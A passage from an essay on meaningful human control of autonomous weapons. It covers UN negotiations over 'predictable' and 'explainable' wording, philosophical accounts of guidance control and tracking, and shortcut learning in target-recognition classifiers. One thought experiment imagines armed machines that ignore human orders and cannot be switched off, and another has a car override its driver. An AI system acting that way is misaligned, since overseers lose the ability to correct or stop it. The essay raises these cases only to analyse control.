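These seem the right grounds for doubt, but an officer can apply the last one only if she knows what information the system uses. This is easy with the anti-radar munition, which uses only radio signals and so cannot have taken the patrol's report into account. With a system that combines video, intercepted calls and movement records, she may be unable to tell whether its prediction already accounts for the refugees. She therefore needs some understanding of the system to be justified in deferring to it, even when its predictions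 are excellent.

She also has to apply all four before launch. If the patrol's report arrives an hour after launch, she will have good reason to withdraw her trust but no way to act on it. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output too readily, addresses whether people notice such grounds for doubt when the output is presented with high confidence and time is short.

### From "are understood" to "can be understood"

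Governments in Geneva spent two years trying to turn these ideas into a requirement. The chair's draft of July 2024, which Article 36 reproduced, required the effects of autonomous weapons to be "adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable". A later version improved on this by adding "to those responsible for their use", since the officer who launches a weapon may not be able to predict its effects even if its designers can.

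The GGE on LAWS draft of December 2025 no longer included the sentence. Instead, it asked states to ensure that those responsible for using the weapons could adequately anticipate and control their effects, for example by limiting the types of target and the duration of the operation. It also asked states to ensure that the weapons' capabilities, limitations and anticipated effects "are understood", through testing and training. Human Rights Watch called for the earlier sentence to be restored, arguing that the characteristics in it were essential to meaningful human control. Those characteristics returned in the draft of July 2026, which the ICRC urged states to preserve.

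The argument was sharpest in the group's last week. According to Hankyoreh 21, Russia, India and Israel objected on 2 September that terms such as "traceable" and "explainable" were unclear. The next day a delegate from the University of Nottingham offered definitions, including one of predictability as the ability to reliably anticipate a weapon's outputs, behaviour and performance under foreseeable conditions of use. Türkiye said that absolute predictability was not a realistic standard for systems that learn. Pakistan replied that nobody was asking for it.

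Some of the sceptics' concerns were reasonable. In a United Nations transcript, the British delegate noted that "predictable", "explainable" and "traceable" have no distinct legal meaning, and that "traceable" usually refers to reconstructing how a system arrived at its output. Reconstruction helps an investigator after a strike but not an officer deciding whether to launch. Australia sensibly suggested that a weapon should be predictable and explainable enough to inform the human judgement that the law requires.

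A joint statement by Utrecht University and the Asia-Pacific Institute for Law and Security argued that predictability is already implicit in the law of war. Commanders must take precautions and weigh the expected harm to civilians, and they can do neither without some ability to foresee an attack's effects. The statement recommended spreading the substance of the four terms through the text instead of listing them as labels. Rain Liivoja, of the same institute, reaches a similar conclusion in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Liivoja on Predictability in the Governance of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). One difficulty he lists is that being unpredictable to the enemy has military value. This looks manageable, because armies have long used codes that their own side can read and the enemy cannot.

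On 3 September the chair kept the disputed terms, with added clarifications, but weakened the verb. He said that an understanding "is difficult to ensure", so the new text would ensure that the weapon "can be understood", according to a United Nations transcript. Hankyoreh 21 compared the drafts and found that the report the group adopted the following evening contains none of the four terms, though it kept the weaker verb. Presenting the report a week later, the chair described a requirement that the use and anticipated effects of the weapons in different circumstances "can be understood", according to a United Nations transcript.

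The chair had a point, since no government can guarantee what an officer understands. But governments could examine officers, as they examine pilots and surgeons before letting them work. The change also matters because the adopted wording makes epistemic control possible without requiring anyone to have it. A weapon "can be understood" if a competent person with the manual and enough time could work out what it will do. Epistemic control requires that the person who decides to use the weapon has actually worked this out, or has learned it from someone who has.

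The group also deleted a ban on using autonomous weapons whose effects in attack "cannot be anticipated and limited". Hankyoreh 21 reports that Israel had proposed keeping only the word "limited", arguing that the law requires a reasonable assessment based on the information available before an attack, but does not require users to foresee a weapon's effects. The United States thought the ban duplicated another paragraph. Austria did not see the problem, since the ban had long been in the drafts without objection.

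Israel's wording is closer to that of Additional Protocol I, which prohibits attacks by means whose effects "cannot be limited" as the Protocol requires. But the Protocol also prohibits attacks that "may be expected" to cause excessive civilian harm, and an officer with no idea what her munition will do has no basis for judging what harm to expect. Deleting the ban leaves that rule in place for the states it binds, but removes the one instruction to apply it to the weapon's own behaviour.

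As Løvold reports, the states that agreed in November to "elaborate" an instrument gave it no clear content, so they could still restore the ban and the stronger verb. Even then, the text would govern only what people know. A munition that cannot detect a surrender will still dive on a surrendered radar, even if the officer using it understands this limitation.

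## Normative control: a weapon whose behaviour answers to human reasons

If the officer knows that her munition won't respond to a surrender, she can use that knowledge before launch, for instance by sending the munition somewhere else, but it doesn't help a crew that surrenders two hours later. Their surrender can make a difference only if the weapon, or something connected to it, responds to the surrender.

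Philosophers studied how behaviour depends on reasons long before anyone applied the idea to weapons, because they wanted to work out when people are responsible for their actions. An addict with an irresistible craving causes his own hand to reach for the drug and may know exactly what it will do to him, but no reason against taking it, however strong, would stop him.

### Guidance control

The addict lacks "guidance control", according to the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who set out their full theory in 1998. By the definition in *A Problem for Guidance Control* (Todd and Tognazzini 2008), an agent has guidance control of an action if and only if the action comes from the agent's own, moderately reasons-responsive mechanism. A "mechanism" here is the way an action comes about, such as deliberation, habit or craving.

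Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity of such a process to recognise reasons and to act on them across a range of circumstances. Fischer and Ravizza call the recognising "receptivity" and the acting "reactivity", and they demand much more of receptivity. The reasons you recognise must form a pattern that other people can understand. Suppose you buy a concert ticket for 50 dollars. If you would have seen a price of 5 million dollars as a sufficient reason not to buy it, you would also have to see a price of 6 million as one. At least some of the reasons you recognise must also be moral.

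For reactivity, they require only one possible situation in which the same process leads you to recognise a sufficient reason to do otherwise and to act on it. They require so little because they think reactivity is "all of a piece", so anyone who can act on one such reason can act on any of them.

The philosopher Alfred Mele tested this with the case of Fred, whose fear of going outside has kept him at home for ten years and made him miss his daughter's wedding. Fred passes the test because he would have gone out if his house had been on fire. Fischer and Ravizza (2000), in *Replies*, accept that he is responsible for staying at home, though they would not blame him. They contrast him with someone whose urge is truly irresistible, and with someone whose actions another person controls by manipulating their brain.

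Many readers will feel that Fred deserves a more lenient verdict. For weapons, though, reactivity is rarely the problem. The munition can steer away from anything, so any reason that reached its guidance system could make it turn. Its problem is receptivity, because it does not detect a surrender or an ambulance.

Todd and Tognazzini's own objection is about receptivity. They imagine a man called Tony who slaps you to amuse a friend. Tony can see that other people's pain is a reason not to slap them, and he sometimes holds back because of it, but he inexplicably cannot see that your pain is a reason not to slap you. His decision process passes the test because it responds to reasons in nearly every situation. Yet he could not have recognised the reason that counted against slapping you, so it seems unfair to hold him responsible.

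Fischer and Ravizza could reply that such an odd blind spot makes Tony's whole pattern of recognising reasons unintelligible. But then he would not be responsible for slapping Jessica either, although he sees that it would hurt her. Todd and Tognazzini conclude that the theory must at least require the ability to recognise the reason actually present.

A weapon could easily have Tony's defect. For example, a munition might break off its attack for hospital ships, friendly radars and air-traffic control, but be unable to detect a surrender. Its manufacturer could truthfully report that it responds to most of the reasons that matter, but the munition could still attack a crew that had surrendered. Calling a weapon reasons-responsive is therefore misleading unless we specify which reasons it responds to and in what circumstances.

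The definition also requires that the mechanism be the agent's own. People make a mechanism their own by "taking responsibility" for it. They must see that their choices affect the world and that others may fairly hold attitudes such as blame or gratitude towards them, and they must base both views on evidence. This excludes a brainwashed person, whose decisions may respond well to reasons but come from a process that somebody else installed.

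Some philosophers doubt that the origin of the process matters. Michael Bratman imagines that a neurosurgeon secretly operates on his brain and gives him a harmonious set of desires that respond strongly to reasons. She has wronged him, but he argues that she may still have produced a responsible agent. Fischer and Ravizza maintain that responsibility depends on history. They point to cases in which two people are too drunk to respond to reasons, yet only one is responsible, because they got drunk in different ways. In an example from Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, a driver who chose to drink is responsible for the crash he causes, but not if somebody had secretly drugged his tea. Fischer and Ravizza concede that such cases don't prove that history also matters when a person can respond to reasons.

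### Making the weapon part of the decision

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven adapt this theory to weapons by allowing the mechanism to include things outside a person's head. They draw on philosophers such as Andy Clark and David Chalmers, who hold that a person's mind can extend into her tools. If an autonomous weapon is part of the process by which people decide and act, we can ask whether the whole process, including the officer, the planners, the sensors and the munition, responds to reasons.

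Accepting this does not require believing that a munition is literally part of a mind. A general's decisions already depend on maps, staff officers and standing orders, and it makes sense to ask whether the whole arrangement would have stopped an attack if there had been good reason to. One part can also compensate for what another fails to detect. A spotter with a radio link could call off the officer's munition when the crew surrendered, even though the munition itself would not detect the surrender. Without a link, no other part of the process can compensate after launch.

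Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven define the responsiveness they want by borrowing the idea of "tracking" from Robert Nozick's 1981 theory of knowledge. In their example, you are watching Federer play Nadal in a Wimbledon final and leave to make coffee. Rain stops play, and the broadcaster switches to last year's final between the same players. You return, see Federer serving for the match, and turn off the television, convinced that he is champion. Play later resumes and he does win. Your belief is true and you had good grounds for it, but it is not knowledge, because you would have held it even if he had lost.

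Nozick therefore adds two conditions to true belief. If $Bp$ means that a person believes $p$, she knows $p$ only if

$$\neg p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg Bp \qquad \text{and} \qquad p \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} Bp.$$

The arrow means "if the left-hand side were true, the right-hand side would be true". To test this, we take the situations where the left-hand side is true, pick those most like the actual one, and check whether the right-hand side is also true in them.

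Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven want a weapon system to track both facts and reasons. Their example of a fact is the presence of children at the target. If $c$ means that children are there and $Rc$ that the system registers them, the system must satisfy $c \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} Rc$ and $\neg c \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg Rc$. They describe the tracking of reasons in words: if the relevant human reasons were different, the system would change its behaviour to match. One way to formalise this is to let $N$ mean that those reasons rule out an attack, $F$ that they favour one, and $A$ that the weapon attacks:

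$$N \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg A \qquad \text{and} \qquad F \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} A.$$

($F$ is not simply the opposite of $N$, because reasons sometimes neither favour an attack nor rule it out.)

Suppose that the officer's munition dives on an enemy air-defence radar, exactly as it should. Whether it was tracking her reasons depends on what it would have done if something had been different:

| What might have been different | What the reasons would have done | What the munition would have done |
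|---|---|---|
| The only emitter was a civil radar missing from the library | Ruled out an attack | Flown on |
| The only emitter was a weather radar that matches the library | Ruled out an attack | Dived |
| The crew had surrendered and left the radar on | Ruled out an attack | Dived |
| Both sides had agreed a ceasefire an hour after launch | Ruled out an attack | Dived |
| The crew had switched the radar off | Still favoured an attack | Flown on |

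The munition was right about the target by luck, as the television viewer was about Federer. The ceasefire would have changed nothing at the radar site, so even a perfect sensor pointed at the target could not have detected the reason to stop.

Whether the weather radar counts against the munition depends on where the munition is flying. If there is no such radar for hundreds of kilometres, encountering one is too unlike the actual situation to matter. The same munition can therefore track the relevant reasons in one place but not in another. Similarly, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that if self-driving cars cannot deal safely with cyclists, planners can keep the cars under control by giving cars and cyclists separate lanes.

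They illustrate a failure of tracking with an example from the Falklands War. A British Goalkeeper system, they write, classified an incoming Exocet missile fired by Argentina as friendly because Britain's French allies used Exocets. The Royal Navy installed Goalkeeper only after that war, so the example is historically inaccurate, though it still illustrates the problem. The commanders wanted to shoot down enemy missiles, but the system responded to the type of missile, much as an image classifier can learn to recognise wolves by the snow behind them.

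Their second condition, tracing, adapts the requirement that the mechanism be the agent's own. At least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand, or be in a position to understand, what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may legitimately hold her to account for those effects.

Tracing requires one person to understand both what the weapon can do and their own responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers know the munition's limits but feel no responsibility for how soldiers use it, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate what it can do. Because no one has both kinds of understanding, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven conclude that the weapon is outside meaningful human control, even though nobody intends to misuse it.

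### Whose reasons the weapon should track

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require the reasons to be human but leave open whether they are those of the operator, designers, programmers or legislators. Suppose the designers have built a munition that will not attack any target within a kilometre of a hospital, and an officer orders it to attack such a target. The munition does not carry out her order because it follows a policy that other people chose. It may still be under meaningful human control, even if it is not under the officer's control.

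In 2020 Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio proposed arranging reasons by how closely they bear on what a machine does. *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control* (Veluwenkamp, 2022) quotes their main example, in which a car steers right because its driver intends to leave the motorway. She plans to go home because an early night will help her do well at work. Her intention to steer right is "proximal", and her professional ambition is "distal". Distal reasons tend to be more complex and further in time from the behaviour. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio extend the scale beyond the driver's plans to the laws and norms of her society. The officer's proximal reason is to destroy a radar in this valley today. Her distal reasons might include opening a corridor for aircraft and winning the war lawfully.

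The scale helps explain how a machine can carry out every command and still fail its user. In 2016 a Tesla driver was killed when his car, in autopilot mode, drove into a lorry. The car would have slowed if he had pressed the brake, so it responded to his proximal intentions. But it did not respond to his plan to arrive safely, because it neither recognised the lorry nor could detect that he would not intervene. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio conclude that better automation can sometimes give people more control. A munition that recognised a surrender and broke off its attack would be an example, since its behaviour would answer better to the officer's reasons without her doing anything extra.

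They also sketch a rule for conflicts between reasons, under which a machine acts on a proximal reason only if that reason does not conflict with a more distal one. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control* (Kozlovski, 2025) recounts their case of Lucy, who asks to drive her automated car herself. The car lets her, but takes over again when it detects an obstruction and she fails to slow down, because her wish to steer now conflicts with her more distal interest in safety.

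This would be a bad rule for weapons, because a more distal reason is not always a better one. An officer's wish to spare a crew of frightened conscripts is proximal, and it may conflict with the plan to open the corridor by dusk. If the law permits the attack, the rule gives the plan priority. However, Mecacci and Santoni de Sio offer the rule only as one possible policy and accept that reasonable people may disagree about which reasons a machine should track.

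### Motivating and normative reasons

Veluwenkamp objects that intentions, plans and goals are not, strictly speaking, reasons. He distinguishes a normative reason, a fact that counts in favour of doing something, from a motivating reason, the reason for which someone acts. On Donald Davidson's influential account, a motivating reason is a pair of mental states, a belief and a desire. Someone who takes an umbrella to work because she expects rain and wants to stay dry has a motivating reason to take it, but if it is not going to rain, she has no normative reason to.

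The officer's motivating reasons can also differ from the normative reasons. She wants to destroy an enemy radar and believes that the one in the valley is still in enemy hands. If its crew has surrendered, a munition would dive if it tracked her motivating reasons but not if it tracked the normative ones.

Veluwenkamp argues that the tracking condition must concern normative reasons, because the theories of responsibility it is based on do. An addict has plenty of motivating reasons, since he desires the drug and believes taking it will satisfy him. He lacks control because he cannot respond to the facts that count against taking it.

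This seems right as an account of the addict, but a machine that ignored people's actual wishes would create other problems. Kozlovski imagines a gambler who tells his self-driving car to take him to a casino, where he will lose his child's college fund. The gambler has excellent normative reasons not to go, but it is far from clear that the car should refuse. A military counterpart is an officer who calls off a lawful and useful strike because of a bad omen. A weapon that responded only to good reasons would carry on with the strike, and I doubt any army would want one. An order to hold fire should stop a weapon even when the reason for the order is poor.

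Veluwenkamp also shows that his reading creates a difficulty for using the tracking condition to work out who is in control, and therefore who is responsible. Some supporters of the condition use it this way: if the weapon responds to the officer's reasons, she is in control of it. This works only if some reasons are hers and not other people's.

Philosophers call a reason "agent-relative" if it refers back to the person who has it. If I should visit a woman because she is my mother, the reason is agent-relative, and a stranger does not share it. If I should visit her because it would make someone happy, the reason is "agent-neutral", and it applies equally to anyone who could do as much good. Classical utilitarians believe that all moral reasons are agent-neutral. If they are right, the officer, the programmer and the defence minister all share a reason to spare civilians, so we cannot tell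 which of them controls the weapon from the fact that it tracks that reason.

Non-utilitarians can worry about this too, because sparing civilians is one of the most plausible examples of an agent-neutral reason and one of the reasons that matter most for a weapon.

Veluwenkamp considers three responses. Supporters of tracking could deny that reasons are agent-neutral, but they would then have to reject many moral theories. They could return to motivating reasons, which always belong to someone, but they could then no longer draw support from theories of individual responsibility. He prefers the third response, which uses tracing to identify the responsible person and limits tracking to how well the weapon behaves.

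### When reasons do not settle the matter

Kozlovski raises a problem that remains even if everyone agrees about whose reasons count. He borrows the philosopher Joseph Raz's example of someone choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist. Neither career is better, but they are not equally good either. If they were, a slightly higher salary in law would settle the choice, and often it would not. Kozlovski calls this "reasons underdetermination" and thinks it is common.

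The officer would face such a choice if two medics were working near the radar. She could attack now, at some risk to them, or wait until they leave and perhaps lose the chance to open the corridor before dark. The danger to the medics and the value of the corridor can't be measured in the same unit, so two conscientious officers might decide differently without either making a mistake. A munition that attacked immediately and one that waited would track the reasons equally well.

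None of the existing proposals solves this, according to Kozlovski. Restricting the machine to normative reasons does not help, because those are the reasons that fail to settle the choice. Some researchers would confine a machine to a "moral operational design domain", a set of situations with explicit moral limits, but hard choices also arise within those limits. Giving each reason a numerical score on the proximity scale would produce an answer every time, but it would assume a unit of measurement that may not exist. He imagines software that calculates the ideal response to a mutiny over unpaid wages, and he thinks this is evidently absurd. Officers have historically responded to such mutinies with anything from negotiation to executions.

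He mentions two ways people might decide such cases. They might make a vague standard precise by adopting one of its reasonable interpretations. Or, as the philosopher Ruth Chang suggests, a person might commit herself to one option and so give herself a new reason to choose it. He leaves open whether either approach could work for a machine.

Underdetermination also makes decisions harder to explain. In another of Kozlovski's examples, a meal-planning system recommends a banana because it is creamy. When the user asks why it did not choose the pear, which is sweet, the system can only repeat that the banana is creamy. Similarly, a log showing that the munition found a matching signal would give a reason for the attack, but would not explain why the munition did not wait for the medics to leave.

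I don't think underdetermination is itself a failure of control, since a soldier who picks one of two permissible options is still in control of himself. But it shows that control requires more than tracking. Tracking can keep a weapon from doing what the reasons rule out, but someone still has to choose among the remaining options. If a programmer set the munition's thresholds years ago with no such case in mind, nobody made that choice.

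### Acting for the right reasons

A weapon might do everything the reasons require without doing it *for* those reasons. In 2015 the philosophers Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued that this makes autonomous weapons morally objectionable. *Autonomous weapon systems and acting for the right reasons*, a short paper that rejects their argument, explains that they think the objection would stand even if such weapons came to make moral decisions as well as people do.

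Purves, Jenkins and Strawser describe a racist soldier who kills only lawful targets, but out of hatred, and a sociopathic soldier who also keeps to the rules but is not moved by moral reasons. Many people would be uneasy about sending either of them to war, even if his conduct were faultless. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think an autonomous weapon is like the sociopath, because it has no attitudes through which it could treat anything as a reason. They do not regard this as decisive, and accept that autonomous weapons might still be worth using if they made far fewer mistakes than soldiers.

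*Should autonomous weapons need a reason to kill* (2022), a reply in the *Journal of Applied Philosophy*, argues that the comparison overrates soldiers. Real soldiers probably act for the right reasons but may not, whereas a machine cannot act for the wrong ones. On this view, the argument favours human troops only if they are ideal, and even then the chance to save lives may favour machines. This is a good answer to the case of the racist, since a munition has no racial hatred. It is less effective against the case of the sociopath, who does not act for wrong reasons either. But we may be uneasy about him partly because we suspect he will misbehave when nobody is watching, and good evidence about a machine's behaviour could remove that suspicion in its case.

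Another reply is that the weapon does not need reasons, because the officer has them. Nobody objects that bullets fail to act for the right reasons. Relatedly, Wood (2025) distinguishes systems that extend their users' will from systems to which users offload it, and argues that a weapon that selects and engages targets without human oversight can be of the first kind. But while the officer had reasons to launch, neither she nor anyone else had a reason to attack this radar in particular. Purves, Jenkins and Strawser think this matters. They accept that the lack of such a reason would count against a landmine that could tell soldiers from civilians in a way that it does not count against an ordinary mine, because only the first would choose whom to kill.

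That result is uncomfortable because it implies that adding a sensor to spare children would introduce a new moral objection, even though they add that the clever mine might well be better overall. Two of them, Purves and Jenkins, later acknowledged with Michael Skerker how hard the underlying intuition is to explain. In *Autonomous Weapons Systems and the Moral Equality of Combatants*, they observe that critics have struggled to show why it should matter much whether a soldier is killed by a machine or by another soldier.

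The objection from Purves, Jenkins and Strawser concerns what is wrong with a killing, not whether anyone controlled it. Normative control requires that the weapon's behaviour vary with human reasons, and a machine can meet this requirement without appreciating any of those reasons. If they are right, an officer could have complete normative control over a strike that was still objectionable.

### Good behaviour without a controller

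Suppose a fleet of armed machines recognises every moral reason bearing on an attack and always acts as those reasons require. Nobody can redirect the machines or switch them off, and they ignore any order that conflicts with morality. They track normative reasons perfectly, yet they seem a clear case of weapons that no human controls. Similarly, a country might be well governed by wise and incorruptible occupiers without governing itself.

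Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven can answer that tracking is only one of their conditions. If nobody involved in designing or using the fleet understands it and answers for it, they would say it is not under human control, however well it responds to reasons. They compare such systems to a brainwashed person, whose behaviour responds to someone else's reasons rather than his own.

But suppose that one retired engineer understands the fleet thoroughly and accepts that people will blame her for what it does. The fleet now appears to satisfy both conditions as worded, though she has no more power over it than before. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that tracing requires people who can take active steps to prevent unwanted outcomes, which would exclude her. But this requirement introduces a power to change the outcome, which Fischer and Ravizza designed guidance control to do without, partly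 because of Harry Frankfurt's cases of people who seem responsible although they could not have done otherwise.

I think a better answer is that people don't control the fleet because its behaviour depends on what is right, not on what anyone judges or wants. It would carry on in the same way if everyone changed their mind. Its commanders would control it if it behaved well because they wanted it to, and if it would behave differently if they wanted something else. Normative control must therefore include some response to people's actual judgements and wishes, which Veluwenkamp's reading leaves out.

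The drawback of including them is that a weapon can be under a person's control while serving her bad ends. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven openly accept this. They describe a commander who knows that her weapon cannot comply with the law of war and uses it in an unlawful attack to gain an advantage. They hold that both tracking and tracing are present, because the weapon responds to her reasons, even though they are wrong, and she understands what she is doing. They consider meaningful human control necessary for a weapon to be morally acceptable, but not sufficient.

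This case also counts against tying control to normative reasons alone. If those reasons ruled out the attack, the weapon failed to track them, so on this view the commander lacked meaningful control over a crime that she planned and carried out. The wickedness of her plan should not count as evidence that she was not in control.

The officer with the anti-radar munition wants to spare crews that surrender. Her more ruthless colleague has an identical munition and wants every matching radar destroyed, whoever is operating it. He has more normative control over his weapon than she has over hers, because his responds to nearly all the reasons he cares about and hers responds to only some of the reasons she cares about. To give her as much control, an engineer would have to make her munition respond to surrender, but it can detect only radio signals.

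## Target selection by proxy features

The officer's munition dives on a certain kind of radar signal because the people who set its target profile expected such signals to come from enemy air-defence radars. The signal is a proxy feature, meaning a detectable feature that correlates with a morally relevant fact without being that fact. The munition relies on a proxy because its radio receiver cannot detect facts such as surrender.

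Every weapon that selects its own targets depends on proxy features, because sensors measure physical quantities. The ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) lists heat, light, movement, shape, speed, weight, sound and electromagnetic signals. Under the law of war, whether a person may be attacked depends on their role, conduct and condition, which no sensor measures directly. Soldiers may attack enemy combatants, and may attack civilians only while those civilians take a direct part in the fighting. They may not attack anyone who is surrendering or who is out of the fight because of wounds or sickness.

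Article 36's *Target profiles* (2019) describes a gap between the things that match a weapon's profile and the things its users intend to hit. A typical anti-personnel mine explodes under anything that presses on it with more than about 10 kilograms. Its users intend it for enemy soldiers, but a child or a goat is heavy enough to set it off. Designers can narrow a profile, but a very narrow one misses real targets whose signals differ slightly from the expected pattern. A crude profile matches more unintended things, so users have to be stricter about where they use the weapon.

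### Accurate for the wrong reason

A detector can have a perfect record and still follow the wrong feature. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven illustrate this with a classifier that distinguished wolves from huskies by the snow in the background. Let $W$ mean that a photograph shows a wolf, $S$ that it shows snow, and $C$ that the classifier labels it "wolf". To track wolves, the classifier would have to satisfy

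$$W \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg W \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg C$$

on snow and grass alike. It satisfied these conditions instead:

$$S \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} C \qquad \text{and} \qquad \neg S \mathrel{\Box\!\!\to} \neg C.$$

If every wolf in a collection of photographs stands in snow and no husky does, a classifier can label them all correctly by detecting snow alone. Its reliance on snow will stay hidden however many similar photographs are added, until one shows a husky in snow.

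Ribeiro and colleagues (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, gave the classifier this fault deliberately, though Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven tell the story as if it were an accident. They hand-picked 20 training photographs so that all the wolves had snow behind them and none of the huskies did, to find out whether people would notice. Their 27 subjects were graduate students who had taken at least one course in machine learning. Each saw ten of the classifier's predictions, including two mistakes, one on a wolf without snow and one on a husky with it. Ten students trusted the classifier to work in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow or the background as something it might use.

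The students then saw the same photographs with explanations that marked which parts of each image had influenced the prediction. After that, only three trusted the classifier, and 25 mentioned the snow. The sample was small and the fault was artificial, but 15 people with relevant training still missed the snow at first, even though they had seen both telltale mistakes.

Another experiment in the same paper shows that a classifier with a higher test score can do worse on data from a different source. One classifier sorted online posts about Christianity and atheism partly by clues such as authors' names. It scored 94.0% on test posts from the same collection as its training data, while a version trained without many of these clues scored 88.6%. On web pages from elsewhere, the first scored 57.3% and the second 69.0%.

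A more famous story, about a military tank detector that learned to recognise the weather instead of tanks, is probably untrue. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects conflicting versions going back to 1992 and finds no primary source for any of them.

### Recognising vehicles with the vehicle removed

Research on radar images provides better evidence. Synthetic aperture radar produces images of the ground at night and through cloud. For over 25 years, researchers have tested recognition software on MSTAR, a public set of these images showing ten types of military vehicle. The best networks now identify the vehicle correctly in about 99% of the images.

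Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, blanked out the middle of every image in MSTAR, a dataset of radar images of vehicles, and trained a network on the thin frame of ground that remained. The network still identified the right vehicle 73.3% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. Researchers first reported this flaw in 2004, and *Automatic Target Recognition on Synthetic Aperture Radar Imagery* (2020), a survey, lists it among the dataset's major defects. Yet more than half of studies in the field still rely on MSTAR, according to *ATRNet-STAR* (2025).

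That paper introduced a larger dataset, with 40 types of civilian vehicle in five kinds of scene. The shortcut is there too. With the vehicle removed, Shaya's network was right 63.3% of the time, against 2.5% for guessing. He then trained networks on two plain scenes, sandstone and bare soil, and tested them on pictures from factories, towns and woodland:

| What the network saw | Accuracy on new pictures of the training scenes | Accuracy in new scenes |
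|---|---|---|
| The whole picture | 96.8% | 22.8% |
| Only the background | 75.6% | 6.9% |
| Only the vehicle | 94.7% | 30.8% |

In new scenes, the background caused some of the network's errors, and hiding it improved accuracy by eight points. But the network given only the vehicle was still wrong more than two-thirds of the time.

Training on more radar images did not eliminate the reliance on background. Shaya also tested SARATR-X, a network pretrained on about 180,000 radar images. It and the first network both scored 99.1% on complete MSTAR images, so the standard scores did not distinguish them. With the vehicle hidden, SARATR-X scored 79.2% and the first network 73.3%.

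Another of Shaya's experiments shows that a gap in a weapon's library can produce a wrong identification instead of an "unknown". He gave a network pictures of 30 vehicle types from the angle used in the test, but pictures of ten other types only from an angle 45 degrees away. The network recognised just 9.0% of the test pictures of those ten types, and labelled 89.5% of them as one of the 30 types shown from the test angle. As a precaution, Shaya suggests that the system, which has the angle of each picture, refer a picture to an analyst when the library has nothing close to that angle.

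The figures come from research networks, so they are not error rates for any army's weapons. Researchers know less about some other sensors. For example, *You Only Look Omni Gradient Backpropagation for Moving Infrared Small Target Detection* (2025) notes that the effect of such shortcuts on detecting small moving targets in infrared is largely unexplored.

### When the detector makes no mistakes

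Even a perfect vehicle recogniser would not identify the people inside a vehicle. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 strike in the Syrian village of Barisha, during the American raid on the leader of Islamic State. About 300 metres from the raid, software from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to targeting, detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed. The ground commander called in an attack, in which two men died and a third lost his right arm. The survivor said they were farm labourers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim of harm and never released the results of a second review. If his account is true, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and the men died because of what someone inferred from it.

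A simple example separates the two steps. Suppose that a weapon detects rifles perfectly and attacks every man who carries one. In a district where 90% of armed men are enemy fighters, it attacks the wrong person 10 times in every 100. In a district where only 20% are fighters, and the rest are herders guarding animals or shopkeepers guarding stock, it attacks the wrong person 80 times in every 100. (Both figures are too low if some of the fighters are wounded or surrendering.)

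The weapon is identical in both districts and never mistakes anything else for a rifle. A better detector would have helped in the earlier example of the 95% accurate one, but here no improvement in rifle detection would spare a single herder. Only further evidence about the men could do that, and it would have to be strong. In the second district the odds that an armed man is a fighter are 1 to 4. For 90% of attacks to be correct, the weapon would need a second feature that is $k$ times as common among armed fighters as among other armed men, where

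$$\frac{0.2}{0.8} \times k = \frac{0.9}{0.1}, \qquad \text{so} \qquad k = 36.$$

Rifles are a worse proxy for fighters than they seem. Most fighters carry one, but the relevant proportion is how many people with rifles are fighters. If every fighter and 95% of other men in a region are armed, seeing a rifle multiplies the odds that a man is a fighter by only $1/0.95 \approx 1.05$. Such rates are plausible. The international lawyer Kevin Jon Heller pointed out in a lecture, reported by the UCLA International Institute (2013), that nearly all men in Yemen are armed.

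### Signature strikes

In American "signature strikes", people chose targets by proxy features. Heller (2013), in *'One Hell of a Killing Machine'*, defines these as strikes on groups of men whose identities are unknown but who show characteristics associated with terrorist activity, and reports that they made up the vast majority of US drone attacks. Opinio Juris' *New Article on the Legality of Signature Strikes* (2012) cites a Reuters report that only 8% of the 500 "militants" killed by drones between 2008 and 2010 were senior figures.

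Heller asks of each strike whether the signature, if present, would be enough in law to make the person a target, and whether there was enough evidence that the person showed it. These questions correspond to the two steps in the rifle example, since a weapon can be wrong about what carrying a rifle indicates about a man or about whether he has one.

The United States reportedly used at least 14 signatures. Heller thought two were lawful: transporting weapons, and being in a known al-Qaeda compound that was in military use at the time. He thought three others could never justify an attack: being a man of military age in an area of known terrorist activity, associating with known militants, and travelling armed in a truck through territory that al-Qaeda controlled. He thought "facilitating" terrorism could make someone a lawful target depending on the help given, such as supplying ammunition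 during fighting but not supplying food.

These are one scholar's legal conclusions. The US government did not publish its signatures or its evidence, and it is not known how often the signatures were wrong, although Heller refers to many documented strikes that killed civilians.

The official method of counting the dead made it harder to find out how often proxies misidentified targets. Opinio Juris' *Signature Strikes* (2012) quotes a *New York Times* report that the Obama administration in effect counted all military-age males in a strike zone as combatants unless explicit intelligence later proved them innocent. Under this rule, a strike on military-age men will look accurate almost regardless of who they were, because the count relies on much the same proxy as the targeting. Measuring a proxy's error rate requires establishing who the dead were by other means.

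### Soldiers use proxies too

A sentry infers that someone is a combatant from proxies such as a uniform, a rifle and the way the person moves, because nobody can see combatant status directly. If relying on proxies made a weapon unacceptable, it would seem to make soldiers unacceptable too.

This objection refutes the view that targeting by proxy is always wrong. Signature strikes also show that people can choose poor proxies without an autonomous weapon. But a sentry can use evidence that nobody listed for her in advance. She may notice that the person with the rifle is herding goats, is about twelve, or has just put the rifle down. Any of these observations can change her mind even though the rifle is still in view.

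Additional Protocol I protects people whom an attacker recognises, or should recognise in the circumstances, as out of the fight. The law therefore expects soldiers to do more than check for a fixed list of features, since the "should recognise" standard would otherwise mean little.

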